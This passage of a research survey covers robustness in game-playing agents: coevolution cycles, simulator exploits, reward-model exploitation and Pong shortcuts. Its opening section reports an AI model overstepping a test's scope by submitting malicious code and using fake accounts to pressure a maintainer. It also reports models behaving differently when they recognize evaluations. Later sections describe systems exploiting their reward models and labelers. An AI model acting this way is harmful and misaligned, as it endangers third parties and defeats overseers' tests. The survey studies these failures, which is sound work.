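In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, discovered that a test of hacking skills had affected people outside the test. Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 was mainly responsible. Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure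 the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

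UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If training made the models less willing to attack, they should also attack less in real use, but the lower attack rate may not carry over if they held back because they recognized a test. UK AISI has also urged caution about its tests of whether models sabotage safety research, partly because models increasingly recognize evaluations.

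Experiments with a Pong network cannot help decide between these explanations, because the network cannot detect that it is being tested. This is probably the skeptics' strongest point, and it has become more important as models have improved. Uuk and colleagues reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025 and found that the evidence then leaned slightly against situational awareness, though a more generous reading of the same studies could have reversed that conclusion.

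Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because a model might behave well only while it thinks someone is checking.

### Winning by exploiting the simulator

A controller can also win because the simulator contains a mistake. Dharna and colleagues describe an example from Baker and colleagues, who trained two teams to play hide-and-seek, a game similar to pursuit-evasion, in a simulated playground with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The first version had no outer boundary. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, using it to block the seekers' view. Baker and colleagues then enclosed the playground and penalized players for leaving it.

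Both teams invented strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as barricading a room or using a ramp to get over a wall. But the seekers also learned to climb on top of a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let players push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall, where the seekers could no longer use it.

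In the second case, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network to predict what would happen next in the video game Doom, and used its predictions as a substitute for the game. They then evolved a very small controller inside this substitute. The controller scored well by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting, and could make a fireball disappear as it formed. These moves don't work in the real game, so a controller that relies on them fails there.

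Training tends to find such mistakes because it rewards them. A controller π gets a score in the simulator of

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

where *J*(π) is the score it would get in the real task and *e*(π) is the simulator's error for that controller. Suppose one controller would score 700 in both. Another would score only 300 in the real task, but a flaw in the simulator adds 600, for a total of 900. Training selects the second controller. A simulator can be accurate for almost every way of playing and still mislead, because a thorough search will look for the few ways of playing where it is wrong.

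A win carries over to the real task only if the simulator is accurate in the situations the winning strategy depends on. Box surfing shows how the simulator handles forces, but not how well the seekers would search a real building.

The same problem affects attacks on trained controllers. Exploitability is defined for the rules the computer runs, including any mistakes in them, so an attacker might win through a bug that no real opponent could use. Experimenters can sometimes rule this out. In You Shall Not Pass, for example, blinding the runner almost completely stopped the attacker, which should not have happened if the attacker had been winning through faulty physics alone.

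### What a toy game can refute

Defenders of small games can concede most of this and still reply that a toy game can refute a general claim. Researchers would have to examine every kind of controller to show that all controllers trained by self-play are robust, but a single counterexample disproves the claim. The Pong player that lost almost every game to an opponent trained against it is one such counterexample. Similarly, the simulated robots that won while lying on the ground refute the idea that only a skillful opponent is dangerous.

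The reply works only against sweeping claims, which developers seldom make. A company is more likely to say that a particular model, with particular safeguards, is safe enough for a particular use. A failure at Pong does not contradict that claim, but it does mean that the company needs evidence beyond self-play or good average performance to defend it. Salaudeen and colleagues similarly argue that a test too weak to support a broad claim can still support a narrower one.

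Attack methods may transfer from games to other systems even when results do not. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), Samvelyan used an evolutionary search to find weaknesses in an agent trained to play a football video game. The search divided the field into 160 cells by the position of the ball and kept the most revealing situations for each cell. Samvelyan then used a related search, Rainbow Teaming, to find many different prompts that make language models produce harmful text, which helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. However, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that applying the same procedure twice is not enough for a valid comparison, so an attacker's win rate in a game cannot be compared with a success rate against a chatbot.

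Few safety tests meet the skeptics' standard. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks and only 53.4 percent came with any evidence of construct validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions in which none covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and found that none had high external validity. They add that researchers may never be able to achieve it responsibly for the most dangerous abilities, because a fully realistic test could do harm. Researchers who reject toy games will usually have to use another imperfect substitute for realistic tests, though this does not make Pong a better test.

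### When one AI system checks another

Even if nobody ever attacks an AI system from outside, its weaknesses could matter because of how developers train it. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes this argument. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that researches AI safety, and its argument has four steps:

1. An attacker with moderate resources can exploit any current machine-learning system that does something non-trivial.
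2. More capable systems will not necessarily be harder to exploit.
3. Most plans for making a powerful "main" system safe use "helper" systems to train or check it.
4. If training rewards the main system for pleasing a helper, the main system will tend to learn the helper's weaknesses.

A common example is a language model that developers train to get high ratings from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts how much people would like each answer. If the reward model mistakenly rates some bad answers highly, training will push the language model toward them. This closely resembles the attacks on frozen victims, with the reward model as the victim and the language model as the attacker, although nobody intended an attack.

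A reward model may be more vulnerable than the victims in these games. The attacker in Roboschool Pong influenced only a few of the victim's inputs, whereas a language model writes the whole answer that the reward model judges.

FAR.AI estimates the risk from the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. The ratings are subjective.

| Safety method | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
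|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

FAR.AI relies heavily on image recognition, and little on games, for its claim that current systems are exploitable. Researchers had been trying to fix the problem in image recognition for almost a decade. One of the best defenses at the time could guarantee the right answer for only 54.6 percent of test images when an attacker made changes too small to see, while the best undefended systems recognized 91.0 percent of unaltered images. FAR.AI also cites a language model that remained exploitable after extensive training against attacks.

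Game results matter most to the second step, where FAR.AI relies on successful attacks on a superhuman Go program. FAR.AI accepts that Go may not be representative, but says it chose the game because it expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit. Without the evidence from these attacks, it would be easier to hope that weaknesses disappear once a system is good enough. Small Pong and pursuit networks cannot provide the same evidence, because their failures might only reflect their limited ability.

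There is direct evidence outside two-player games that systems learn to exploit their helpers. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required, with the goal of covering every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began adding comments to its simple puzzles saying that they required advanced skills, and the second model labeled the puzzles accordingly. The collection looked varied, but many of the labels were false. Similarly, Rainbow Teaming's search for harmful prompts ended up exploiting the model that scored them.

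FAR.AI identifies a risk but does not show that every such arrangement must fail. In a forecast it calls subjective, it gave a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. Developers can also protect a helper without making it robust to everything. For example, ACES stopped the false labeling by showing the labeler only the code, without the comments.

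## Does beating each new rival mean improving against all rivals?

The case for training players through competition depends on them keeping their old skills as they learn new ones. A player can lose old skills and still beat its latest rival, and two populations can keep beating each other's latest tactics without either getting better overall.

### How progress can go in a circle

Simione and Nolfi explain the problem using two pursuer strategies, A and D, and two evader strategies, B and C. A beats B, C beats A, D beats C, and B beats D.

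| | Evader B | Evader C | Pursuer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer A | Pursuer wins | Evader wins | ½ |
| Pursuer D | Evader wins | Pursuer wins | ½ |
| Evader's average | ½ | ½ | |

Suppose that all the pursuers start as A and all the evaders as B:

1. The evaders are losing, so they switch to C, which beats A.
2. Now the pursuers are losing, so they switch to D, which beats C.
3. The evaders go back to B, which beats D.
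4. The pursuers go back to A, which beats B, and both sides are where they began.

Every switch turns a loss into a win, so an experimenter who watches only the current matches sees constant improvement. But each player beats exactly one of its two possible opponents, so its average stays at one half. If A and D have similar networks, and B and C do too, a few mutations are enough for each switch, and the cycle can go on forever.

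A pursuer that chose between A and D by coin toss would also average one half. No evader could hold it below that, whereas A and D each lose every time to the right evader. The average does not show this difference in exploitability.

Nolfi and Floreano found the same pattern in their Khepera robots. Predators that chased could usually catch prey that kept still near a wall, but prey that drove fast could outrun them. Predators that waited in one area could catch fast prey as they came past, but not prey that kept still. In the best of ten runs, the prey took up fast driving at generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and returned to it at generations 58 and 98. The predators began waiting at generation 10, switched to chasing after 28 generations, and went back to waiting at generation 57.

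The real cycle was messier than the one with four strategies. Each tactic had many variants, and the right tactic only improved a robot's chances. The prey also combined their two tactics by circling slowly until they detected a predator and then racing away. In principle this works against both kinds of predator, but the prey sometimes detected the predator too late, especially when the predator came from a side where the prey had no sensors.

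The prey's poor eyesight may explain much of the cycling. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view, both sides kept improving for many generations. They argue that nearly blind prey can refine a tactic only so far before a better predator forces them to switch to another. Prey that can see the predator have more room to improve their current tactic.

### Testing players against the past and the future

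When Miller and Cliff ran the kind of experiment they had proposed in 1994, they had to work out how to measure progress. In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), they described evolving 100 pursuers and 100 evaders for 700 generations. The controllers were *recurrent* networks, in which signals can loop back, so earlier observations can affect the next move.

Researchers usually follow evolution by plotting each generation's score, but in a chase the score depends on both sides. If pursuers and evaders improve at the same rate, the scores stay flat. If the pursuers' scores fall, either the pursuers have become worse or the evaders better. Miller and Cliff therefore also tested current players against opponents from earlier generations, whose abilities are fixed, and found progress that the raw scores had not shown.

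A CIAO ("current individual versus ancestral opponents") plot is a grid with the player's generation along one side and the opponent's along the other. The color of each cell shows how well the player did. Each player meets only opponents from earlier generations, so the results fill a triangle. In a steady arms race, every player does well against all earlier opponents. A cycle produces stripes, because a player does well against some past generations and badly against others.

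The progress had limits. In a 1996 paper, Cliff and Miller reported that pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, while evaders usually evolved eyes that pointed sideways or backward. But in a passage that Nolfi and Floreano quote, Cliff and Miller described both sides as "rather specially adapted to their opponents' current counter-strategies".

Nolfi and Floreano's own method, the *master tournament*, adds opponents from future generations. The best player of each generation meets the best opponent of every generation, so the results fill the whole square grid. Here are the pursuer's results in a master tournament for the first four generations of the cycle above, with one switch per generation.

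| | Evader of generation 1 (B) | Generation 2 (C) | Generation 3 (C) | Generation 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer of generation 1 (A) | Win | Loss | Loss | Win |
| Generation 2 (A) | Win | Loss | Loss | Win |
| Generation 3 (D) | Loss | Win | Win | Loss |
| Generation 4 (D) | Loss | Win | Win | Loss |

In a perfect arms race, pursuers would beat all evaders from earlier generations (below the diagonal) and lose to all evaders from later ones (above it). Here the pursuer of generation 4 loses to the evader of generation 1, and the pursuer of generation 1 beats the evader of generation 4. Over many generations of cycling, the two halves of the square come to look alike. Nolfi and Floreano found no significant difference between the halves even in the best run of their original experiment.

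A full master tournament takes a lot of computation, since 500 generations require 250,000 pairings. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, used only every tenth generation, which reduced the number to 2,500. Their players were simulated creatures made of blocks and controlled by neural networks, and each tried to end up closer to a cube than its rival.

One of their grids shows how selection can discard an excellent player. Around generation 110, one population had a champion that could beat every sampled champion the other population produced in the entire run. About ten generations later, it had been replaced by a creature that finished closer to the cube against the rival at the time, which was all the scoring rewarded. The other population soon produced a creature that could beat the replacement and took the lead, although the discarded champion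 would have beaten that creature.

Researchers still use grids of this kind. *ShuttleArena* (2026) describes self-play in a simulated badminton game, with matches between saved versions of the player and a fixed pool of opponents. A version could be strong against recent opponents and still vulnerable to an older style. After training switched from recent opponents to a more varied selection, later versions beat many of the earlier ones by wide margins. Each cell in the grid covers 200 rallies, so results for evenly matched players are uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way, and small differences between cells may be due to chance.

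### Local, historical and global progress

Much of the confusion about arms races comes from using the word "progress" for different things. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, separates three meanings. Let *F*(*a*, *O*) be the average score of player *a* against a set of opponents *O*. A new player *a*′ is an improvement on its ancestor *a* if

$$F(a', O) > F(a, O)$$

The kind of progress depends on who is in *O*.

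| Kind of progress | Opponents in *O* | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Current opponents | Compare scores against the latest rivals |
| Historical | All opponents met so far | CIAO plot |
| Global | All possible opponents | Opponents from separate runs, and, less reliably, future opponents from the same run |

The definitions compare a player with its ancestors by their results against the same opponents. A new player does not have to beat those opponents, or beat its ancestor head to head, to count as an improvement. Miconi gives the example of a player that beats everyone except one rival, which itself loses to everyone else. The rival wins their match but has far worse results on average.

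Every switch in the four-strategy cycle is local progress, but none is global progress. The evaders' first switch, from B to C, is also historical progress, because A is the only pursuer they have met. Once a side has met both of its possible opponents, its two strategies have equal records against them, so no later switch is historical progress.

Natural selection directly produces only local progress, because a player's survival depends on the opponents it actually faces. Most experimenters want global progress, but nobody can test a controller against every possible opponent. The practical substitute is to test it against opponents from other runs, which it has not faced before.

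Miconi and Channon tested the champions of four populations, from two separate runs, against one another. Two champions from one population beat almost all of the 150 opponents they faced. Several others from that population had the same perfect record against the rivals in their own run, but did much worse against outsiders. Another population had some champions with perfect records against the weak rivals in their own run, yet it performed worse overall than a population that had faced stronger rivals and had no champions with perfect records.

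Global progress differs from low exploitability because it is judged by average results against all opponents. A player that loses to one opponent and beats all the others has an almost perfect average but is still highly exploitable.

### Why an archive secures only historical progress

A hall of fame, or archive of past champions, removes the advantage of cycling. If the archive contains both B and C, switching from pursuer A to pursuer D gains nothing, because A and D each beat one of those two opponents. Selection then favors only a pursuer that does better against B and C together. Kumar and colleagues found that a longer history of opponents greatly reduced the number of cycles in Core War.

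As Miconi explains, an archive makes local and historical progress the same thing, because past opponents are now among the current ones. It does not make them the same as global progress, because it contains only opponents that appeared in that run. If the archive holds ten of 100 possible opponents, a controller that beats all ten could still lose to the other 90.

| | Beats in the archive (of 10) | Beats outside the archive (of 90) | Beats in total |
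|---|---|---|---|
| Old champion | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| New champion | 8 | 40 | 48 |

Selection favors the new champion even though it is much weaker overall. Such mistakes become less likely as the archive grows and covers more of the possible opponents, but a real game has far too many for an archive to include a large share of them.

The computer scientist Sevan Ficici proved that this problem remains even if the archive never discards anyone, as long as "better" means a higher average score. He also showed that historical progress does guarantee global progress when the goal is instead a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Under that rule, a replaced champion never has to be brought back. Miconi points out that this guarantee requires a lot of resources, because the experimenter has to keep every opponent, test new players against all of them,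 and usually let a champion be a random mixture of several controllers.

Nolfi and Floreano tested an archive by having each robot face ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations, instead of the champions of the last ten generations. In the master tournament, the robots now improved steadily and refined their tactics instead of replacing them. In the more important test, the best robots from ten runs with the archive competed against the best from ten runs without it. When the prey were nearly blind, the robots evolved with the archive were somewhat better, though by less than the master tournaments had suggested. When the prey had cameras, the robots evolved without the archive tended to be better, even though the archive had again produced steadier improvement within its own runs.

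These mixed results help explain why researchers disagree about the hall of fame. Simione and Nolfi cite the experiment as evidence that archives produce less effective robots, but this was true only when the prey had cameras, and results varied a lot from run to run. The evidence against archives is therefore weaker than they suggest, but it does show that steady historical progress can accompany worse play against outsiders.

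*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) had language models write strategies for an adversarial game, then tested the strategies against five opponents used in training and five held back. Strategies from one method, ShinkaEvolve, won 78.0 percent of games against the familiar opponents but only 34.2 percent against the new ones. Strategies from another method, FAMOU, won 74.3 percent against the familiar opponents and had the smallest drop against the new ones.

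### The Generalist algorithm

Simione and Nolfi built the held-back test into evolution itself. Their Generalist algorithm looks for *opportunistic* changes, which help against the opponents a robot is training on and hurt against others, and discards the robots that have them. Each side has 80 robots. One side evolves while the other stays fixed:

1. Sort the 80 opponents into ten groups, according to which robots they do well against. Pick the best opponent from each group, so that the ten are strong and differ from one another.
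2. For each of these ten opponents, pick the robot that does best against it.
3. Let the ten chosen robots evolve against the ten chosen opponents for 100 generations. In each generation, every robot produces one mutated copy, which replaces it if the copy scores at least as well.
4. Test the ten evolved robots against all 80 opponents, including the 70 held back.
5. Rank the ten evolved robots together with the original 80, and keep the best 80 of the 90. Results against strong opponents count for more.
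6. Repeat from step 1. Every 500 generations, swap roles so that the other side evolves.

The filtering happens in steps 4 and 5. Suppose a robot starts with an average score of 0.5 against everyone. During step 3, it improves to 0.9 against the ten training opponents but drops to 0.4 against the other 70. Ignoring the extra weight for strong opponents, its new average is (10 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.4) / 80 = 0.46. The evolved robot now ranks below its ancestor, which is still in the population, so it is more likely to be among the ten that the algorithm discards. Ordinary coevolution that scored the robot only against its current rivals would have recorded a big improvement, from 0.5 to 0.9.

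Machine-learning researchers use the same idea when they test a network on data kept out of training. Simione and Nolfi admit that doing well against 80 opponents does not guarantee progress against all possible ones. They argue that strategies that work against many different opponents are rare and are likely to work against new opponents too.

To test the algorithm, they simulated two-wheeled robots 17 centimeters across in a 3-by-3-meter arena. The prey was slightly faster than the predator, and both could see in all directions. Each controller was a recurrent network defined by 442 numbers. They also ran two variants of the standard algorithm. The simplified version chose the ten strongest opponents without grouping them and used plain averages. The "vanilla" version held back no opponents, so every robot evolved against all 80 rivals. Each version ran five times for 150,000 generations.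 The table gives the last generation that showed a significant improvement over an earlier one.

| | Standard | Simplified | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical progress, predators | 130,000 | 140,000 | None |
| Historical progress, prey | 140,000 | 140,000 | None |
| Global progress, predators | 80,000 | 90,000 | None |
| Global progress, prey | 120,000 | 110,000 | None |

Here, global progress means that later robots do better than earlier ones against the opponents of generation 150,000, which neither group had faced. The vanilla robots made no global progress after the first 10,000 generations, although their tactics kept changing. Adding an obstacle to the arena did not change this.

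The standard version's scores also show that raw fitness can be badly misleading. The predators improved a lot, but their scores against the prey of their own time fell over the generations because the prey improved more. At the end of the run, the predators scored only about 0.25 against current prey, but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000.

In a final comparison, the standard version produced the hardest opponents on both sides. Its predators did significantly better against prey from the other two versions than against prey from their own, and its prey likewise did better against the other versions' predators. Simione and Nolfi credit the filter for the advantage over the vanilla version. The comparison does not completely isolate the filter's effect, because the vanilla version also lets all 80 robots evolve at once. In the Generalist algorithm only ten evolve at a time, so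 the opposition changes more slowly and older tactics may survive longer.

### Four algorithms compared over 75 billion steps

The largest comparison so far is by Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*. They used the same kind of simulated robots and arena, with recurrent networks of 23 inputs, 25 internal units and two outputs. A chase lasted up to 1,000 steps, and an earlier capture again meant a higher score for the predator and a lower one for the prey. They compared four ways of choosing opponents:

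- *Archive* is the hall of fame. A single parent network on each side evolves against ten opponents drawn at random from all past champions of the other side.
- *Maxsolve\** limits the archive to 25,000 champions. When it is full, the algorithm removes a champion that another one matches or beats against opponents from every period.
- *Archive\** evolves ten parents on each side, which all add champions to one shared archive. The aim is to make the archived opponents more varied.
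- *Generalist* has 80 parents on each side and no archive. Every 20 generations, it copies ten parents at random, evolves the copies against ten strong opponents, and tests them against all 80. A copy replaces one of the worst parents only if it outperforms that parent.

Everything else was the same, including the evolution strategy, which tested 40 slightly altered versions of a parent against ten opponents each. Each algorithm ran ten times, and each run lasted 75 billion steps of simulated play, or at least 75 million chases. The Generalist's extra tests counted toward that total, so it had no advantage in computing time.

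Nolfi and Pagliuca found that all four methods made global progress overall, but only the Generalist algorithm did so without setbacks. They divided each run into ten equal phases and held a master tournament between robots from the start of the run and from the end of each phase. With all four methods, later robots mostly did better than earlier ones, including against opponents from later phases. The Generalist robots improved in every phase, while robots evolved with the other three methods sometimes got worse from one phase to the next. This difference explains two claims in the paper's abstract that seem to conflict: that all four methods lead to global progress in the long term, and that only the Generalist algorithm produces global progress during evolution.

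Even this result applies to averages over ten runs, which can hide a setback in one run if the other nine improve. It does not show that every Generalist run improved without setbacks.

To compare the methods directly, Nolfi and Pagliuca took the best predator and best prey from the end of each of the 40 runs and had every predator chase every prey. The table combines the average scores from *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* with a measure of steadiness, which is the number of phases, counting back from the end, over which the final robots did better and better against older opponents.

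| Algorithm | Predators' average score | Prey's average score | Phases of steady improvement (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 | 4 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 | 4 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 | 3 for predators, 5 for prey |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 | 10 |

The Generalist champions were significantly better than those of every other method, and the Archive\* champions were significantly better than the Archive champions. Maxsolve\* and Archive did not differ significantly. Two Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods, and two Generalist prey did equally well against the other methods' predators. Many of the best robots could drive both forward and backward and chose the direction to suit the situation. This behavior was most common among the Generalist robots.

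Nolfi and Pagliuca also ran a cross-test to check whether robots score higher against another method's opponents than against their own method's. Generalist predators scored 0.12 to 0.14 more against prey from the other methods than against Generalist prey. Generalist prey scored 0.23 to 0.27 more against the other methods' predators than against Generalist predators. All these differences were significant and agree with the ranking in the table.

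The experiment is good evidence that coevolution can escape from cycles and produce robots that do better against unfamiliar opponents. The Generalist's lead may come partly from variety alone, rather than from filtering out opportunists. The method kept 80 parents on each side, compared with one for Archive and ten for Archive\*, and going from one parent to ten improved the archive method considerably. All the runs also used the same chase in the same arena, and Nolfi and Pagliuca leave open whether the results hold in other games.

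### A strong predator that spins in place

Scores in individual matches varied widely around the averages. For every method, the standard deviation was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even good champions did very badly against some opponents.

The eighth Generalist predator was one of them. It was generally effective, but one prey, the seventh champion, could make it spin harmlessly in place by moving back and forth. Another predator kept repeating the same attack when a prey from an Archive\* run circled it counterclockwise, and the prey could avoid the attack every time. Nolfi and Pagliuca report that such failures were rare among the champions.

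Such weaknesses may seem rare only because nobody searched for them. The champions came from separate runs, so the oscillating prey had not evolved against the predator it defeated. The predator's weakness turned up by chance in tests against 40 prey. A deliberate search might find similar weaknesses in champions that beat all 40.

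## Do Pong agents learn the game or a shortcut?

Coevolving robots face opponents that change, but an agent trained on the standard Atari version of Pong plays the same scripted opponent in every game, so it can come to depend on that opponent's behavior. The Atari Pong screen contains a visible *shortcut*, which is a cue that predicts the right action during training but fails when the environment changes slightly.

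### How the enemy paddle gives away the ball

The scripted opponent follows the ball even when the ball is moving toward the agent, so the agent can return the ball either by tracking it or by lining up with the opponent's paddle. Both methods win points, and training rewards only points, so it does little to favor tracking the ball.

Suppose heights run from 0 to 100 and the agent's paddle reaches 8 units above and below its center. The agent copies the height of the enemy paddle. The table shows four shots, first with an enemy that follows the ball slightly late, then with one that freezes after hitting the ball.

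| Ball leaves the enemy at | Ball reaches the agent at | Following enemy is at | Agent is off by | Frozen enemy is at | Agent is off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 66 | 4 | 30 | 40 |
| 50 | 45 | 46 | 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 80 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 80 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 40 | 20 |

The copying agent returns all four balls in the ordinary game. Against the frozen enemy, it returns only the second ball, which happens to arrive near the height it left from. An agent that watched the ball would return all four in both games, so the two agents can't be told apart by their scores in the ordinary game.

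### The kill shot

One way to look for a shortcut is to ask which parts of the screen affect the network's choices. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this for a Pong agent that beat the script more than 95 percent of the time. They blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how much the network's output changed:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

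*I* is the current screen, *I*′ is the same screen with a blur around the point (*i*, *j*), and π_*u* is the list of scores the network gives the possible actions before turning them into probabilities. If the blur changes the scores for up, stay and down from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 2), the result is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If the scores stay the same, the result is 0. Repeating this every five pixels produces a heat map called a *saliency map*.

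The agent often won with a "kill shot" that the scripted opponent could not return. The maps showed that while the ball approached, blurring the agent's own paddle changed the output, but blurring almost anything else, including the ball, made little difference. After the agent hit the kill shot, only blurring the ball had much effect. These results suggest that the agent was not luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top, as Greydanus and colleagues had thought from watching it play.

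Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism. If the ball and the opponent always respond the same way, a precise series of moves wins the point every time, and the agent hardly needs to look at the game. They took this as evidence that the agent was not robust and had overfit to one opponent.

This is plausible, but the maps alone can't establish it. The network had a memory, and the blur affected only the latest frame, so the agent could have been following the ball from earlier frames. In a preliminary test, the memory mattered most just before the ball reached the paddle, which also fits that explanation. Changing the opponent and checking whether the kill shot still worked would have been a more direct test.

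### Why maps of attention can mislead

A saliency map works well for detecting a shortcut when the cue is somewhere a good player would never look. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert network would make. They trained some networks to imitate the expert with these hints and others with random pixels in the same place. Both kinds played at or above human level and looked the same in play, but the maps clearly showed which ones were using the hints.

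The maps also helped non-experts. Of 31 students who watched two such networks play Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, 35.5 percent correctly picked the one without useful hints as more robust. That share rose to 58.1 percent when the students had the maps.

The enemy paddle is a harder case, because a good Pong player has reasons to look at it. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that maps of agents that depend on the enemy highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that understands the game. But because a map shows which regions affect the output and not what the network uses them for, an agent that chose its position 90 percent by the enemy paddle and 10 percent by the ball could produce the same kind of map.

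Atrey, Clary and Jensen (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019) found that researchers often overlook this gap. They collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, one agent's map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When they moved the gap sideways, the pattern did not move with it in the way this explanation predicts. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as prominent on the map as the agent's own character. Replacing the score with random numbers harmed the agent's play much more than replacing it with a fixed number, but the maps looked similar in both cases.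 They recommend using maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments.

### Freezing the enemy

HackAtari makes that experiment possible for Pong. Atari's source code is not public, so Delfosse and colleagues had to work out what each part of the console's memory does. The height of the enemy paddle appears in memory cells 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

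The LazyEnemy version compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier to tell which way the ball is moving. If the ball is moving toward the agent, it resets the enemy paddle to the height at which the paddle hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the script takes over again. If anything, this should make the enemy weaker, since it starts chasing each return from an old position.

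In the 2024 experiments, agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, averaged 16.0 in ordinary Pong and −12.6 against the lazy enemy. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the enemy's, so it runs from −21 to +21. Agents trained against the lazy enemy from the start scored 18.1 against it. PPO can therefore master the altered game, so the first group's failure must come from what they learned in the ordinary game.

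Blüml and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with six training methods, training for 200 million frames instead of 10 million. Most of the agents came from other researchers' public collections. DQN stands for deep Q-network, and C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are later versions of it. IMPALA learns from many games running in parallel. The last column of the table shows the change in each player's lead over random play, calculated from the published scores.

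| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy | Change in lead over random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| People with brief practice | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |
| Random moves | −20.6 | −20.6 | 0% |

A score of 19 means winning about 21 to 2, and a score of −15 means losing about 6 to 21. Five of the six methods went from winning to losing heavily, but the sixth, IMPALA, barely changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its smoother updates or its way of collecting experience may have helped, but they did not test this. IMPALA was also one of the two weakest methods in ordinary Pong, so it may have relied less on the enemy paddle to begin with.

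The human players also did poorly. They lost by about the same margin as the failing agents, and the uncertainty ranges of the two groups' scores overlap a lot. The human data for Pong show that freezing the enemy did not make the game noticeably harder, but they don't show that people play the altered game much better than the networks.

### Other games and the human study

Pong was one of 17 games in the 2025 study, each with one to four variations. Every method's overall score dropped significantly, although IMPALA's average remained above expert human level. IMPALA held up in Pong but lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15 games chosen for comparison with people.

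Some agents failed after simple changes to a game. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When all the cars were stopped, M-DQN's score fell from 34 crossings to less than one, while people's scores doubled from about 18 to 36. In Boxing, turning the agent's character red reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1.

To check that the variations were not simply harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online. Each person practiced one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation of it for 15. The analysis included 128 of the 160 people who finished, with eight or nine per game. Scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that chased the player constantly, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

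The variation always came last, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. People could also keep learning during those final 15 minutes, whereas the networks' weights were fixed. A second group that played the original game throughout would have separated the effect of practice from that of the change. Still, gains as large as those in Freeway are unlikely to come from practice alone.

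A drop in score can also have different causes in different games. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her baby and can earn points by punching monkeys on the way. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts in 2024, PPO's score fell from 1,838 to 0. But agents trained on this version also scored 0. The original agents had probably never learned to reach the baby, and removing the monkeys took away their source of points. Pong gives clearer evidence of a shortcut, because agents trained on the altered Pong learned to play it well.

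### Agents that see objects

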